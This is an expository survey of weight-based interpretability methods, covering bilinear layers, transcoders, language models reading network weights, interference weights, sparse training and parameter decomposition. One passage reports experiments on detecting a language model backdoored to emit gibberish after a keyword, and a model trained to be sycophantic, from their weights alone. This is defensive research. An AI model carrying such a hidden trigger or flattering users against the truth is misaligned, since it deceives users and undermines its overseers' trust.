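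xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ · x)²

Each eigenvector makes its own contribution, with no cross terms between them.

A neuron with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) outputs (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The matrix of products wᵢvⱼ has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and its symmetric part has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvalues of the symmetric part are 1, with eigenvector (1, 0), and −1, with eigenvector (0, 1). So the first input raises the output and the second lowers it, whatever their signs, which is hard to see from w and v.

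Because of the squaring, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its negative. An image that partly matches both gets a weak response, because the two matches cancel before squaring. A bilinear neuron can therefore respond to a change of texture in either direction by computing x². Its eigenvalue is 1, whereas the virtual weight through the pair of ReLUs in the boundary-detector example was 0.

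Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with a single bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They computed Q for each class and drew its eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive but mostly detected evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing model, the main eigenvectors detected edges, including the gap between trouser legs.

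Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, so these readable eigenvectors account for nearly all of the layer's accuracy. The leading eigenvectors from separate training runs were also similar, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Viewed as images, the eigenvectors also showed overfitting in models trained without regularization, which relied on a few outlying pixels. Adding random noise to the training images produced eigenvectors that looked more like digits.

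Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer from a public interpretability challenge. A network had learned to label an MNIST image "true" if it resembled either a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image, and contestants had to work out the rule. An earlier solution needed the dataset, a hint and a combination of methods. In a bilinear version of the network, one eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and its eigenvector was close to the image of the 1. This is a good demonstration of exact recovery from weights. But the task suited the method, since a squared dot product is a natural way to detect an image or its negative, and they had to train their own network because the method does not work on the challenge's original architecture.

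In language models, they used sparse autoencoder features to describe the layer's inputs and outputs. They rewrote the tensor so that each entry gave the effect of two input features on one output feature. This revealed a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token when the current token is "not". A few eigenvectors also approximated many output features well. The interactions come from the weights, but the autoencoders learn their features from activations, so the units depend on data, as they did in Gorton's study of curve detectors.

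Earlier work found that bilinear layers outperform ReLU layers in language modelling and come close to SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current models. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, they reached the same loss for equal training time and a slightly worse loss for equal data. A greater limitation is that developers have to choose bilinear layers before training, so the method can't explain existing models that use other layers. Models with several bilinear layers are also harder to analyse. A second layer multiplies outputs that already contain products of two inputs, which gives products of four, and the simple sum of squares no longer describes the whole computation.

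### Transcoders and WeightLens

To study an existing model, researchers can replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to produce the same output from the same input with only a few units active at a time. Each unit, or feature, reads from the residual stream through an encoder vector and writes a decoder vector in proportion to its activation.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, start from a formula that Dunefsky and colleagues introduced in 2024. On a given token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

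attribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder · the later feature's encoder)

The dot product is a virtual weight that stays the same for every input, while the activation varies. For example, a decoder of (2, 0, 1) and an encoder of (1, 3, 1) have a dot product of 3. If the earlier feature has an activation of 0.5 on some token, it contributes 1.5, and if it is inactive, it contributes nothing.

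The nonlinear function is still present, but inside each feature, where it determines the activation. The same formula would work for two ordinary neurons in different layers, but transcoder features are usually easier to name. The formula covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Contributions that pass through an attention head also depend on its attention scores. A version that includes indirect routes holds all the nonlinear steps at their values for one particular input.

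Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a method called WeightLens on the fixed part. It describes a feature by the tokens that activate it and the tokens it promotes, without using a dataset of example texts or a language model to write the description. It assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others, which it measures by the z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean. Starting with the earliest layer, it takes each feature through three steps:

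1. It multiplies the token embeddings by the feature's encoder and keeps tokens with a z-score above 4 in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. These are candidates for what activates the feature. It also multiplies the decoder by the unembedding and uses the same thresholds to find the tokens the feature promotes.
2. It computes the dot product of the encoder with the decoder of every feature in the earlier layers. Features with a z-score above 3 count as strong inputs, and their token descriptions become further candidates.
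3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature. It then merges different forms of the same word.

The third step needs a forward pass because a fair number of false connections pass the thresholds. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed 3 by chance, or about 22 false connections from each earlier layer in a transcoder with 16,000 features per layer. The promoted tokens have no comparable check, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat that part of the description as optional.

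For features that respond to particular tokens, WeightLens's descriptions matched or beat those from methods that show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active. Another language model judged the descriptions, so the evaluation relies on the kind of tool that WeightLens avoids. WeightLens also needs a transcoder already trained on activations, although it needs no dataset to describe a feature.

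Many features depend on context, however, and have no stable description in terms of single tokens. One feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on references to something the text has already mentioned, which could be almost any word. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a second method, CircuitLens, for such features. It runs the model on a large set of texts, traces which earlier tokens contributed to the feature and through which attention heads, and gives only those tokens to a language model to describe. CircuitLens finds patterns that WeightLens misses, but it relies on activations.

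### Language models as readers of weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) tested whether a language model could do the reading itself. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small game-playing networks as text and asked which game each network played. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks. It named all four games correctly, including Breakout, which it identified from 17,253 weights with a stated confidence of 99%.

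Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test three times. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each got 12 out of 12 right, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. The answers therefore came from the weights, but the models didn't need the hidden layers to find them. The games take place on a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt said which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. An input that is never active during training keeps its small initial weights, so the first layer's weights show where each kind of object appears. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned the first layer into a heatmap with three lines of Python. A person can recognise Breakout's paddle along the bottom row and the maze in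 Pac-Man.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games to test whether Astra could read more than the layout. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but said the player collected moles by stepping on them. In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement and the target correctly, but never worked out that the ship fired the bullets. It did better on the third, a shooting game in which the player never leaves the middle row. In one of three runs, it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because the network had strong weights for those actions even though the player couldn't move vertically.

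Kundu (*Same Fix, Different Weights*, 2026) trained networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, so that the first layer would not contain a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the bytes with unusually large weights, but it often identified Pong and Breakout by recalling published information about which byte holds the ball or the paddle. For Ms. Pac-Man it found the important bytes but had no map to match them to, and it was wrong all five times. In a second experiment, Kundu padded networks for four simple control tasks so that they all had the same numbers of inputs and outputs. Claude mostly named whichever known task had those numbers, and got 7 of 20 right with one padding and 6 of 20 with another. The second padding was also tested on copies with the hidden units reordered. Across all 28 responses for that padding, Claude was right in the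 seven that mentioned padded or unused inputs and wrong in the other 21.

A test on an image classifier showed even more clearly that a reader can get the arithmetic right and the meaning wrong. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs with four vehicle classes and six animal classes. He moved the vehicle classes to different outputs and gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5. Claude found from the final layer which four outputs belonged together, but it named the classes in the dataset's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it called the automobile and truck outputs deer and horse. Ahmed ran this test only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be more than any reader could do.

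Attention heads were easier to read, as one would expect, because their QK and OV matrices contain no nonlinear function. Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of small language models and a Python session, but forbade it to run any part of the network. Claude multiplied the weight matrices much as Elhage and colleagues had done, and its list of copying heads included the correct one in all 15 runs. It was much worse at identifying the language of the training text. It answered "English" every time, although two of the three models had learned Python code and romanised Japanese.

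Some nonlinear layers can still be read from their weights. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write the weights of a Breakout network directly, without training, and then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into a Python program. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two units in the first layer track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Both models also found that the network's moves do not depend on the bricks.

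Only 4% of that network's weights are non-zero, and many are so large that its decision units act as on/off switches. A network trained in the usual way on the same game has almost no zero weights, and the median size of its weights is 0.08. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model could read a trained network. But because the sparse network also has nonlinear layers, the result suggests that the main obstacle is the number of interacting units rather than nonlinearity.

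For safety, it matters more whether a language model can find a hidden fault. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when they had mixed the poisoned examples into the whole of training. When they had added them only at the end, it picked the right one in 7 of 10, which is weak evidence that it did better than guessing. It never found the keyword. In the runs where the poisoned examples were mixed throughout training, Astra's evidence was a few rare tokens whose embeddings had been trained in only one of the models. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

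Results for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, were mixed. Astra failed to pick the sycophantic model from its weights in all four of Takehi and colleagues' attempts, while Claude succeeded in all six of Kundu's. Kundu had supplied the vocabulary and embeddings, so Claude could compare how strongly the heads in each model copied answer labels such as "A" and "B". There were only three pairs of models. Half the training examples used such labels, which made the difference unusually easy to see in the OV circuits.

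## Telling working connections from interference

WeightLens has to run the model to filter out false connections, and even perfect features wouldn't solve this problem. In superposition, features have overlapping directions, which forces the weights between them to overlap too. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition, and they call the extra connections it creates interference weights. These weights either do nothing for the model's performance or make it worse.

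### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to pass on three features unchanged. The ideal weights form an identity matrix, with a 1 from each feature to itself and a 0 everywhere else. But the features have to go through a layer with only two dimensions, so the network represents them by three vectors of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

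The network multiplies each feature's vector by the feature's value and adds the results. To recover feature i, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's vector, wᵢ, and applies a ReLU. The virtual weight from feature j to feature i is therefore wᵢ · wⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This weight is 1 from a feature to itself, as intended, but −0.5 between different features, where it should be 0.

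If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the output is correct. If features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1, the output for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If all three are active with a value of 1, the vectors cancel and every output is 0. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

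Positive overlaps cause errors even when only one feature is active. With five features spaced evenly in the plane, an arrangement that some toy models learn, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and the weight between them is about 0.31. One active feature produces an output of 0.31 for each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 removes these false outputs but lowers the active feature's own output from 1 to 0.69.

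### Two definitions and some cheap substitutes

Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones. Under the second, a weight is real if removing it raises the loss, the model's average prediction error, and is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The −0.5 entries in the example are interference under both definitions. The results differ for a weight that should be 1 but is 0.8. It contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second because removing it raises the loss.

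Neither definition is practical for a large model. The ideal weights are known only in a toy problem, and estimating them elsewhere would mean training a far larger network with a separate weight for every pair of features. Tens of millions of features form more than 100 trillion pairs, so there are also too many weights to remove one at a time.

Keeping only the large weights does not reliably separate real connections from interference. Olah and colleagues built a toy model that squeezes 128 features through 16 dimensions to carry out a random computation, and its real and interference weights overlapped in size. They compared four easily computed proxies for a weight's effect on the loss: its size, how often it has any effect, and two kinds of average attribution. The proxies looked much more promising when the researchers measured how much of the total benefit to the loss the selected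 weights kept, rather than how many real weights the proxies found. Olah and colleagues describe all of these results as very preliminary.

The attribution scores come from Anthropic's circuit-tracing work in 2025. Let V be the virtual weight from an earlier feature i to a later feature j, let aᵢ and aⱼ be their activations, and let E stand for an average over a large body of text. Expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA) are

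ERA = V × E[aᵢ, counted as 0 wherever feature j is inactive]

TWERA = V × E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

If two features are never active together, both scores are 0, however large V is. Suppose instead that V is 0.5, feature j is active on 10% of tokens, and feature i has an activation of 2 on those tokens. ERA is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, and TWERA is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

These scores can remove large connections that the model never uses. But a tiny virtual weight can score highly just because its features often occur together. And if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active at the same time, so the important inhibitory weight between them scores 0.

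### Interference in a trained language model

Toy models don't show whether interference weights exist in a network trained on text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English and code. They left out normalization so that they could multiply the matrices along each path exactly, and used a transcoder with 4,096 features to describe the MLP layer. They then calculated every virtual weight among the tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that pass through the four attention heads. There were about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters.

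The training text includes some titles in capitals, and the model correctly predicts that "ACETYLCHOLIN" ends in "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN". On the direct path from input to output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This error has little effect because other paths lower the logit of "utions".

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities change when one removes the weight. For a weight w that affects the logit of token j,

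effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ (1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation at the weight's source and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. For example, take two weights from a source with s = 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The smaller weight is more than 500 times as effective.

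Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For the same kind of weight,

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0)]

If w is positive, the logarithm is never above zero, so the weight can help only where j is the correct next token. Since "utions" never follows "IN", the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful whenever it has any effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". The most effective of those goes to "T", and the second most effective goes to "E".

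The largest weights are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had large, helpful weights to the tokens that make up Chinese characters, but the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words promoted Arabic script. For a feature that fires at line breaks in code, the weights that mattered most were inhibitory. The feature had only a weak positive weight from the newline token. Attention supplied the information that the text was code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stopped the feature from firing on them. Effectiveness captured this inhibition because, for weights into features, Turner and colleagues recalculate whether the feature would fire without the weight.

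Among the sampled weights, the most effective were all helpful. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so no cutoff separates them. The model's starting loss was 3.38 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing 85% still leaves about 50 million of the one-layer model's 331 million virtual weights.

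Better scoring probably won't reduce that number enough. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. This figure alone is weak evidence that so many weights are helpful, since random errors around zero would also make about half of them positive. However, tens of percent remained helpful when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero. They also estimated that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. Even 2.43% is 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's parameter count.

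They are therefore looking for a better basis, or set of units, for describing the model. Rules that need thousands of weights between single tokens might need only a few between groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech.

Both scores also need data. Turner and colleagues averaged effectiveness over about 537 million tokens and helpfulness over a billion, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. A weight that does nothing on this text could still matter on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They think alignment researchers can probably ignore most of these weights, but aren't fully convinced. If they are wrong, filtering weights by their effect on ordinary text would hide some of the behaviour that safety researchers most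 want to find.

### Training models with few weights

One way to get fewer connections is to train a model to have few nonzero weights. A neuron with only a few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

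Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on general code.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main parts of the circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those this task doesn't use. Gao and colleagues found the circuit using data from the task, but they are optimistic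 that someone could have understood it without such data.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. The model detects nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They expected a long list to dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. The same inputs also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

However, sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is also still difficult. Gao and colleagues tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations, but those results are preliminary.

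A small circuit can also give the wrong explanation. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the sparse-training experiment and found circuits that were small and easy to interpret but unfaithful to what the model was computing. Drori warned against judging circuits only by size and loss.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time from the MLP layers, showed a language model the text where the predictions changed most, and asked it for a short Python function that picks out the positions where the weight matters. They then put the weight back only at those positions. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and putting it back at those positions leaves a rise of 0.002, the function has recovered 80% of the effect. To pass, a function had to recover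 at least 75% of the effect while picking out no more than half of all positions, and the opposite function, which picks out all the other positions, could recover at most 25%.

The strictest test, called the robust rate, required a function to keep passing reliably on average across ten new samples of text. By this measure, 15.0% of the non-zero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had an explanation, as did 9.6% of those from a sparse model that Drori had trained on children's stories. The rates were 1.5% in Drori's dense version and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. (The range of 12 to 31% in the paper's abstract uses another measure.) Sparse training clearly helps, but most non-zero weights still have no reliable explanation. The explanations also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

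### Decomposing the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained model and looks for better units inside its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which reads along v_c and writes along u_c, like a piece of a singular value decomposition. Those pieces must be perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. Parameter decomposition allows more, as superposition requires. Training selects subcomponents to meet four conditions:

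1. They add up to the original weights. (Δ makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.)
2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the unneeded ones, partly or completely and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each one is as simple as possible.

The third condition is the strictest. Suppose two subcomponents cancel, as the two paths did in the boundary-detector example. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as needed. The condition also rules out using a separate subcomponent for every training example. Those subcomponents could reproduce the model's outputs without revealing how it works, but switching on some of the others would change the output.

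Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe how the method developed. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used components as large as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced smaller subcomponents and tested removing them at random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), by Bushnaq and colleagues, also searches for the removals that do the most damage. It was the first version to decompose a whole language model.

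That model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. With only those switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.95, a level the original model had reached after about 11% of its training. The third condition held only approximately. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the output had changed moderately, but after 320 steps it did not resemble the original at all. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a strong enough search can exploit interference among the unneeded subcomponents, but they don't know how much robustness to require.

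One of their examples supports Drori's warning. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents switched on, the probability rises to 0.895. These form two paths, one carrying "female" from "princess" and one predicting a pronoun after "lost". But the probability falls below 0.0005 when the most damaging combination of the other subcomponents is also switched on. A circuit of 150 subcomponents keeps it at 0.443 under the same test. The six are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of the computation, including whatever suppresses other words.

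The subcomponents also make the QK circuit easier to read. For each pair of query and key subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly the pair affects attention at each distance, using activations only to determine the sign. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its strongest distance-dependent connections were to two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Together, these connections detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". Most query and key subcomponents have weights in several heads, so someone studying one head at a time would see only part of each.

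Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts that process chosen inputs and leave the rest of each matrix as one large component. They extracted the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they found subcomponents that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the output directions of these subcomponents swapped the completions and barely affected other text. This is good evidence that the subcomponents do what they appear to, because training never optimised for such swaps. However, short memorised phrases are easy to edit, and the method may miss mechanisms that duplicate each other.

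It is less clear whether VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, ASPD, which pairs each subcomponent with a sparse feature of the activations. The feature determines when the subcomponent is active, and training makes the active subcomponents reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than of the whole model. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix from each of three models. They then showed a language model four examples that activated one subcomponent and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

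| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

VPD stayed close to chance on the two larger models even when Cao and colleagues ignored its weakest activations, which had greatly improved its scores in Bushnaq and colleagues' study. But VPD's developers had tuned it for a whole four-layer model, and different settings might suit a single matrix in a large one. ASPD also doesn't require subcomponents to add up to the original weights, or inactive ones to be removable in any combination. Its subcomponents are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to trust that they reflect how the model works. A transcoder, which Cao and colleagues treat as a special case of ASPD, did about as well on Qwen-3-8B.

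Interference can also return when researchers connect the new units. Turner and colleagues expect it in the virtual weights between subcomponents, since these also pass through the residual stream. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents and used the connections between them to trace the John-and-Mary circuit. They ranked most of these connections by multiplying each virtual weight by the average output of the earlier subcomponent on tokens where the later one was active. This is essentially the same calculation as ERA, so even with the new units they needed data to tell which connections the model uses.
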